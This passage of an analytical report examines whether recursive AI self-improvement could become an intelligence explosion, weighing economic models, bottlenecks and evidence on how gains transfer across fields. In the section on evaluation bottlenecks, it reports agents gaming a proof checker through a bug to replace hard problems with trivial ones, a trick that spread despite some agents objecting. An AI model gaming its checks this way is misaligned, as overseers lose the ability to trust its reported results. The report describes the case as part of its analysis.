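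Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people overestimate their own speed-up and labour is only part of research effort. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point gap exactly. Staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Anthropic staff have since informally estimated that they are 12 times as productive, but with newer models, which probably score higher. If so, the gain would be spread over more points and might still fall short of the threshold.

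The threshold is at least as uncertain as the observed figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting gains from every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers the companies would have to publish to settle whether the loop has passed the threshold.

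Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, as neither of those early models helped much with research. AI has also become better at choosing the next step in research. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human researchers at this 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

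The average is also misleading if the gain per point has been rising. If the gain started near zero in February 2025, climbed steadily and averaged 9 per cent, the last of the 16 points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the true speed-up was only twofold, the last point would have added about 9 per cent. So the average doesn't show that the latest models are below the threshold, but the survey is too rough to show that they are above it.

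### Telling a strong loop from fast progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 as better evidence than a survey. Burtsev's model uses a number like the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each infected person infects. For AI, the number compares how much one improvement helps to produce later ones with how much harder the later ones have become. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

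In this model, more staff or more computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Another company's reproduction number could pass 1 with almost no visible change at first, because the effect starts small. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each improvement contributes to the next over several cycles, not just how fast progress is.

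The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an extra improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how much research the company does in each cycle.

Burtsev also shows that the loop can be stronger across the industry than inside any one company. Suppose each improvement at one company leads, on average, to 0.7 improvements there in the next cycle and 0.4 at its only rival, which learns from published work or hires staff. If the rival's improvements spread in the same way, the reproduction number is 0.7 for each company alone and 1.1 for the two together. A calculation for Anthropic alone, such as the one with 15 and 9 per cent, could leave out this spread between companies.

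### Generation time and growth to infinity

Taken literally, the equation that gives a tenfold speed-up after 17 months has A reaching infinity after 19 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. The Jones equation with AI labour produces a singularity whenever λ exceeds β. Chan and colleagues accept that real limits would prevent this, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. He also argues that the mathematics makes singularities look easier to reach than they are.

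The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time one pass through the loop takes the generation time.

Suppose each round of improvement adds A² to A, starting from 1. After the first five rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. If A instead grows continuously, at a rate of A² per round, it reaches infinity in the time one round takes.

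To reach infinity by a particular date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computer chips. They then run on the new chips and work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4, they would complete infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year.

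Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, and every later one takes three months. At the end of the fourth year, chips are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed increases 16-fold every year, which is very fast but still exponential growth.

Ord proves a general version of this result. When improvement comes in rounds, A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

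- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

For A to grow without limit in a finite time, the rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Solomonoff's rounds do, so adding the same small amount to A each time is sufficient. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their length approaches zero but their total has no limit. The loop then completes only finitely many rounds before any given date, and larger steps can't make up for this.

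Ord considers it very unlikely that developers could shrink the generation time towards zero. An agent can already rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and gains from rewriting it would run out if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months to design and carry out, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades to develop.

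Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is a rare borderline case in continuous models. Ord finds that it becomes the default when improvement happens in separate rounds with a minimum generation time. He thinks progress in a plausible explosion would start at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate, until A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

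These results make it harder to detect a singularity in advance. If a measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would appear to be heading for infinity under the standard equation. But growth can follow that pattern forever without reaching infinity. Whether it does depends on what happens in all future rounds, which past measurements cannot establish. Ord still counts a strong loop in recent data as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

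Even without a singularity, the process could be unsafe or unmanageable. Ord gives the example of a steady tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year.

### More AI labour or greater intelligence

The step L = C × A adds copies of an AI without making any copy more intelligent, so the result is an efficiency explosion. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine the two.

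For research, it matters a great deal whether a gain produces more copies of a model or a more capable model. As Ho and Whitfill remark, an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Chan and colleagues offer a version of the equation in which each gain makes the model more capable. This version assumes that doubling training efficiency makes the AI workforce worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption may understate the effect, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, or overstate it, since nobody has measured how much research a given gain in intelligence produces.

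The theory and the data also concern different kinds of efficiency. The step from efficiency to labour is exact only if A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, whereas the published estimates of the returns measure how efficiently developers can train one. The two might improve at similar rates for the same amount of research, but there is no evidence that they do.

Even infinite growth in A would not necessarily mean unlimited intelligence. Ord illustrates this with a measure from engineering, the average time a system works between failures. An AI that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks for each failure, and one that fails at one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. Raising the success rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent on one kind of task is enough to make the measure infinite. Similarly, an infinite score on METR's time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort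 of computer work in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn continuously or from few examples.

Algorithmic efficiency could have the same limitation. With unlimited effective computing power, today's methods would solve many verifiable tasks, but Ord thinks they might not succeed at tasks whose output can't be cleanly scored. In the Jones equation, A could therefore rise without limit while the AI researchers it describes remained worse than people at teaching a child or settling a dispute.

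## What could slow the feedback loop

In the Jones equation with AI labour, researchers are the only input to research. Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, includes tasks that AI may not be able to do, and has to wait for training runs to finish. Any of these could slow progress even if the returns to research effort are above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour, but the company's supply of chips for experiments stays the same. How much faster research goes depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the limited number of experiments by designing each one more carefully and dropping bad ideas early. If they are complements, most of the extra researchers end up waiting for chips.

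Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In this example, both inputs have equal weight, output starts at 1 and computing power stays fixed.

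| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the version of their model where the second input is raw computing power, the estimate is 2.58. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when two inputs are substitutes.

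In the other version, the second input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour and experiments are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the largest training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

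The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small training runs. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, however. If a company can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that number doesn't grow unless the experiments can become even smaller relative to the largest models.

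The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power that year and final training runs 10 per cent. The ratio affects the elasticity only if it changes over time. A constant ratio also implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

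Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But in the example above, doubling the labour alone raises output by 47 per cent at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 33 per cent at 0.5, a difference too small for most managers to detect. The difference would be clearer with ten times the labour, which would multiply output by 4.6 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

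### Algorithms that need large training runs

Fixed computing power could also limit how much a better algorithm helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

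Experiments with training runs of different sizes accounted for much of the missing progress. To reach a modest loss, an LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. By extrapolation to the large training runs of 2023, the switch to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes counted gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360.

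Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the two changes that depend on scale supplied 88 per cent of the total. For a small enough training run, all the progress of that period might amount to only a factor of 20, whereas ten years of better chips would amount to a factor of 32.

These results support Chan and colleagues' warning that past data may overstate the returns to research effort. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as annual progress of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If research effort triples each year, the returns are about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, whereas Cunningham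 and colleagues used 1 in their own calculation.

Better algorithms could stop raising capability if compute stopped growing. In an extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If a company has 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further efficiency gains have no effect until the company gets more compute.

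Their reply to this worry is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were building large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of computing power. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have that reason, as academic researchers already do to some extent. The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had about 29 million weights. More careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs, and the study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies could test the reply by publishing efficiency gains at several fixed sizes of training run, including gains from methods that AI found.

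### Research tasks that stay hard to automate

Thorstad's point about slow components applies to research too. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work instantaneous and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before, research speeds up only tenfold. If the share AI can't speed up falls to 5 per cent, the maximum speedup rises to twentyfold, and at 1 per cent it is a hundredfold. Progress could therefore keep accelerating without full automation, as long as that share shrinks quickly enough.

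In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach this conclusion for a whole economy, in which different kinds of research help one another and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is weaker support for an explosion driven by software alone, because it also counts gains from the rest of the economy.

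Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how fast AI must improve to keep the feedback loop from slowing when the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If 10 per cent of the work still needed people, two doublings would cut that share to 4 per cent and then 1.6 per cent, raising the maximum speed-up from 10 times to about 25 and then 62 times.

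Those ceilings assume that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. They are higher if people can partly replace slow tasks with fast ones. Research with a hard share of 10 per cent could speed up about 370-fold with unlimited AI labour, under Tadepalli's main estimate of how far tasks can replace one another.

AI labour is limited, though. If AI learned to do more tasks but became no more efficient to run, a company would only spread the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that an acceleration can last only if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles both the ceiling and the work that AI gets out of each chip. On the central estimates, each doubling raises the ceiling about 11-fold, which is well above the requirement, and the work per chip 2.1-fold, which is barely above it. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the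 inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

The estimate for hard tasks is probably too optimistic, because a task's length is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments but chose the wrong ones. Deciding whether a result matters might take a person only five minutes but still be hard to automate after AI can do a month of programming. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the other frictions could still stop an acceleration that meets both requirements.

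Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. Repeated ratings for each category would show whether the share of work that is hard to automate is shrinking or the same few tasks remain. The largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's model is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, which AI companies could also measure on their own leading models.

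### Training runs and factories

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation needs nine months of research followed by three months of training, making the research instantaneous would cut the cycle from 12 months to 3, and only shorter training could cut it further.

If algorithmic efficiency triples, a company can train a model as good as its last one in one month instead of three, or spend three months on a better one, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could instead keep improving the same model after pretraining, but they say it is unclear how far this can go. This approach has produced a large gain at least once, since OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o on the capability index with roughly the same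 pretraining loss.

If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the one before, the series takes ten weeks however many researchers work on it. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could postpone an explosion that the standard equation predicts.

Better chips take longer still, because companies have to manufacture them and build data centres, which can take years. Genewein and colleagues expect this physical work to slow self-improvement however fast digital researchers think. Software improvements don't have to wait for factories, but they rely on the chips a company already has. It therefore matters more whether experiments have to grow and whether new algorithms need large training runs.

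For each new model, companies could publish how long research, training and testing took, and how much of the improvement came after pretraining. A three-month pretraining run seriously limits the speed of the feedback loop if most of the improvement still comes from pretraining, but matters much less if most of it comes later.

### Growth spurts when AI improves only one part

AI might be able to improve only some parts of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

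A part with no such limit can still produce only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose a training run costs 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI doubles that part's efficiency, the total cost falls:

| Doublings of one part's efficiency | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
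| 1 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6% |

The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Early on, the feedback loop might look strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with parts that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many to test.

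How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes, which would suit AI well. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute 72 per cent of the gains they could account for, again measured on a logarithmic scale, to the single switch from LSTMs to transformers. If future progress also depends on rare design changes, AI that is good only at small, measurable improvements would run out of improvements to make.

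METR has seen agents stall in this way. Its researchers, including Cunningham, had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from one run, and a stronger model might get further before it stalls. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether agents keep getting further.

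Burtsev models the same rise and fall with the reproduction number, which has to stay above 1 for improvements to build on one another. In that model, each research approach has a limit, and progress gets harder as researchers near it. With Burtsev's illustrative settings and a feedback strength of 5, the number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when 60 per cent of the possible progress is complete, and reaches 0.5 at 80 per cent. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. To distinguish a spurt from more lasting acceleration, companies would need to report which parts of training AI has improved, by how much, and how much room for improvement is left.

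### Other bottlenecks in DeepMind's list

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks on the way from AGI to superintelligence, including a shortage of training data. Another, evaluation, bears directly on self-improvement because strong AI quickly reaches the top of existing tests or finds flaws in them. In one case they cite, a group of agents was trying to prove mathematical conjectures when one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the others.

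AI can write new tests and help people check answers, but nobody knows how to build a test of general ability that works once AI is better than every human judge. Companies could measure the problem by recording the share of improvements on internal tests that disappear on new tasks or in ordinary use. If that share rises as AI does more of the research, evaluation is falling behind the research.

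The "abstraction barrier" is more speculative. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, argues that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may not be able to form new ones. According to the report, a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If the barrier is real, AI might get stuck when progress needs a fundamentally new idea, and testing such ideas against the physical world would take time. Genewein and colleagues reply that large groups of AIs might still far exceed human organisations even if no single AI crossed the barrier.

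Developers could try a version of this test by training a model only on text from before a known discovery, then giving it the experimental evidence that led to the discovery. Success would count strongly against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret because there may be too little early text to train a capable model.

Money and equipment could also run short. Training larger models requires more chips, energy and investment, and the chips may spend a growing share of their time moving data instead of calculating. Genewein and colleagues expect these limits to matter most if progress depends on scale, and much less if it comes from better algorithms. Revenue from AI could fund its growth if it rises fast enough, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still rely largely on outside investment. Measuring how much extra revenue and investment each gain in capability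 brings would show how long companies can keep expanding.

Governments and the public could also slow AI development deliberately, especially after a serious accident. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Competition between companies and between countries makes slowing down harder, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments will manage to coordinate. Experiments can't settle whether people will slow development, because that depends on choices they have not yet made.

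## Whether faster AI research broadens AI's abilities

Even if nothing slows the feedback loop, it might make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at law, medicine or building work. AI's abilities would then stay as uneven as they are now, or become more so. The outcome depends on how much improvements in algorithms also raise abilities that aren't used to improve algorithms.

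### A model with narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve AI algorithms, and broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. "Narrow" describes what the abilities are for, so a system with strong narrow capabilities might still read papers, write code and plan projects. Better algorithms can improve both kinds, but only narrow capabilities help improve the algorithms further. This feedback loop can therefore speed up while broad capabilities barely change.

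In the Jones equation with AI labour, algorithmic efficiency, A, accelerates when the combined exponent, E = 1 + λ − β, is above 1.

Broad capabilities have to meet a further condition. The pass-through is the percentage by which they rise when A rises by 1 per cent, and their growth rate is A's growth rate multiplied by the pass-through. If A's growth rate doubles while the pass-through halves, broad capabilities grow no faster than before. They accelerate only if A's growth rate climbs faster than the pass-through falls. In symbols:

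E + S > 1

S, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1 per cent. It is negative when transfer weakens as algorithms improve.

Suppose that broad ability, B, depends on A and on a fixed amount of data, D = 100, so that 1/B = 1/A + 1/D.

| A | B | Pass-through | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
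| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

The first tenfold rise in A makes B more than five times as large, but the last raises B by only 9 per cent. If E is 1.3, algorithms keep improving at an accelerating rate, but growth in broad ability stops accelerating when B reaches 30. When A is 1,000, doubling it would raise B only from 91 to 95, whereas doubling the data would raise B to 167.

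A lasting plateau in broad ability requires transfer that keeps weakening. If transfer were weak but constant, with every tenfold rise in A raising B by 26 per cent, for example, the pass-through would always be 0.1 and S would be zero. Broad ability would then grow only a tenth as fast as the algorithms, but it would still accelerate whenever algorithmic progress did.

Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to beat people at optimising algorithms, as computers already do on many well-defined problems, but too little data exists for other practical work. They call this clean split between algorithms and other work a strong simplification. A "narrow" acceleration might well include much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the economy while leaving AI's abilities exceptionally uneven. For capability as a whole, they argue that S is close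 to zero. But they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes few fields where data are scarce.

### Training on mathematics and code

Researchers can test one kind of transfer directly by training a model with reinforcement learning in one field and testing it in others. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described experts as divided over whether gains in reasoning would carry over beyond mathematics and programming. Most of the evidence came from those two fields.

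In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. They trained one version with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Each figure here is the average of four tests.

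| Type of test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as programming and medical questions | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, following instructions and similar tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper gives the average of the four scores as 60.0, but it is 51.0. Two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7, while the medical score rose by 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage than imitation, which cut the model's score on conversation and similar tasks by more than half. Huan and colleagues link the damage to how far training shifted the model's internal activity. That can't be the whole explanation, because another imitation-trained version shifted three times as far on these tasks and still scored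 higher, at 29.0.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields where a model had trained and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The second average depends heavily on four models, three of which lost more than 20 points outside their fields and one of which gained more than 20. The other 14 lost an average of only 0.3 points. Models that had trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on questions about law, finance, medicine and similar subjects.

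In their own experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and the gap grew as training continued. A different starting model, with 3 billion weights, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

What a model already knows may explain some of the variation. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from each of six fields. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other fields. They got much better at logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting what a program will do only when they trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models see a great deal of mathematics, code and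 science in pretraining, so practising almost any kind of reasoning helps them use that knowledge. On one type of logic puzzle, two 7-billion-weight models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1 per cent or less, while a model of the same size trained on all six fields, including such puzzles, scored 39 per cent.

Results conflict even on whether training in mathematics improves programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, whereas *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that mathematics training helped with both logic and coding. The difficulty of the training problems may partly explain the conflict. When Cheng and colleagues used mainly hard mathematics problems instead of a full mix, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 16 to 22 per cent, but the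 score on simple programming tasks fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the training material and the scoring. Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used 5,000 prompts. An automatic checker scored only the final answer, while a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers, scored the whole response.

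| Practice material and scoring | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at programming, although the training included almost no programming. Its score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4. Its chat score, judged by another AI model, rose considerably, probably in part because the starting model had never learned to answer like an assistant. But it reached only half of what chat training achieved. More checkable data did not help. A model trained with an automatic checker on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, scored 30.3.

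Chat training, by contrast, improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Hu and colleagues also found that training on knowledge-heavy questions raised mathematics scores. This counts against the idea that self-improvement would broaden AI automatically. A loop that runs on checkable research tasks depends on transfer from checkable work to everything else, and that transfer was weakest in these experiments.

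These models are far smaller than the ones AI companies use for research, so the effects may not be the same size in leading models. The experiments also test only whether practice at one skill improves another. An AI researcher could also broaden AI by inventing a training method that works in every field, which experiments of this kind would not detect.

### Time horizons outside software

Another approach is to compare how fast AI has improved in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, to nine benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times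 shorter but were growing at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

If one field's horizon is 50 times shorter than another's and both double every four months, the first field stays 23 months behind. At Tesla's pace of one doubling every 20 months, the gap keeps growing. Over five years, Tesla's horizon would become eight times as long, while one that doubles every four months would become about 33,000 times as long. But Tesla's pace is still steady. METR found no field in which exponential progress was clearly slowing, so there was no sign of the plateau in the example with fixed data.

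However, METR had few fields to examine where AI was improving slowly. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that these benchmarks hardly test. Some of the gaps between fields may also have superficial causes. On one computer-use benchmark, the designers traced 75 per cent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, although models did about as badly on another benchmark that let them read a web page's code.

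METR's 2026 updates mostly cover software. A May notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the tasks have become too easy. The same page reports that agents do substantially worse when scored on the overall quality of their work than when a program checks the result. In a January note, METR (2026) repeated that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. For computer use, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in November, and newer agents may have narrowed that gap.

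Past progress is also an imperfect guide because it came from both better algorithms and more training compute, and the added compute may have helped many fields at once. Tadepalli gives 131 days as the doubling time of METR's time horizon for software since 2023, and uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46 per cent of the growth and compute the rest. If compute had stayed fixed, the same algorithmic progress would have doubled the horizon only about every 285 days. An acceleration driven by software alone would have to reach other fields through better algorithms, and past progress doesn't establish how evenly algorithms raised ability across fields.

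### How gains in AI research could spread

The example with fixed data assumes that better algorithms get no more out of each piece of data. If every hundredfold rise in A instead made the same data ten times as useful, data that counted as 100 when A was 10 would count as about 3,160 when A was 10,000, and B would reach 2,400 instead of 99. As A kept rising, the pass-through would settle at 0.5 instead of falling towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. If so, data need not become a bottleneck.

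AI could also build practice tasks for fields that lack them. Liu and colleagues describe several systems that create their own training material. Absolute Zero generates reasoning problems for itself to solve and runs code to check the answers. R-Zero trains one model to write problems and another to solve them, so that both improve.

Three versions of Absolute Zero were among the 18 models that Hu and colleagues compared, and their results differ wildly:

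| Size of model | Change in programming | Change in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | −6 | +3 |
| 7 billion weights | +30 | −23 |
| 14 billion weights | +25 | +24 |

Swings this large may partly reflect whether a model learned to format its answers as a test expects. A model's scores in other areas can rise or fall sharply when it creates its own practice, but three models are too few to show why.

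Better programming helps directly in any field where people can express the work as code. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of three-dimensional scenes, which agents now create by writing programs for modelling software and game engines. Architectural drawings or company accounts could benefit in the same way, although code can run correctly and still produce an unattractive building design.

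In the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes, abilities are mostly separate, so developers have to pay for every improvement in every field. Real developers already spend heavily on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component in benchmark scores, though developers might spend this way even if training in one field greatly helped others.

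AI labour could make this kind of breadth much cheaper. Thousands of agents could write exercises, clean up records and draft marking schemes for one profession after another. Cunningham and colleagues add that revenue from more capable AI can pay for data, and that the economic growth it brings generates more data. AI's abilities would then broaden because AI had automated the work of training it in each new field, even if skill in one field never carried over to the next.

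### Slow feedback and unclear success

Agents can write exercises quickly, but they may have to wait for real-world results to get the answers. Chan and colleagues expect a lack of data to limit some fields much more than others. They cite a projection that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress, and they note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks avoids both limits in mathematics and coding. Agents doing AI research can also test a change and quickly see whether it helps. In biology, progress may depend on real experiments, whose results are slower, noisier or more expensive.

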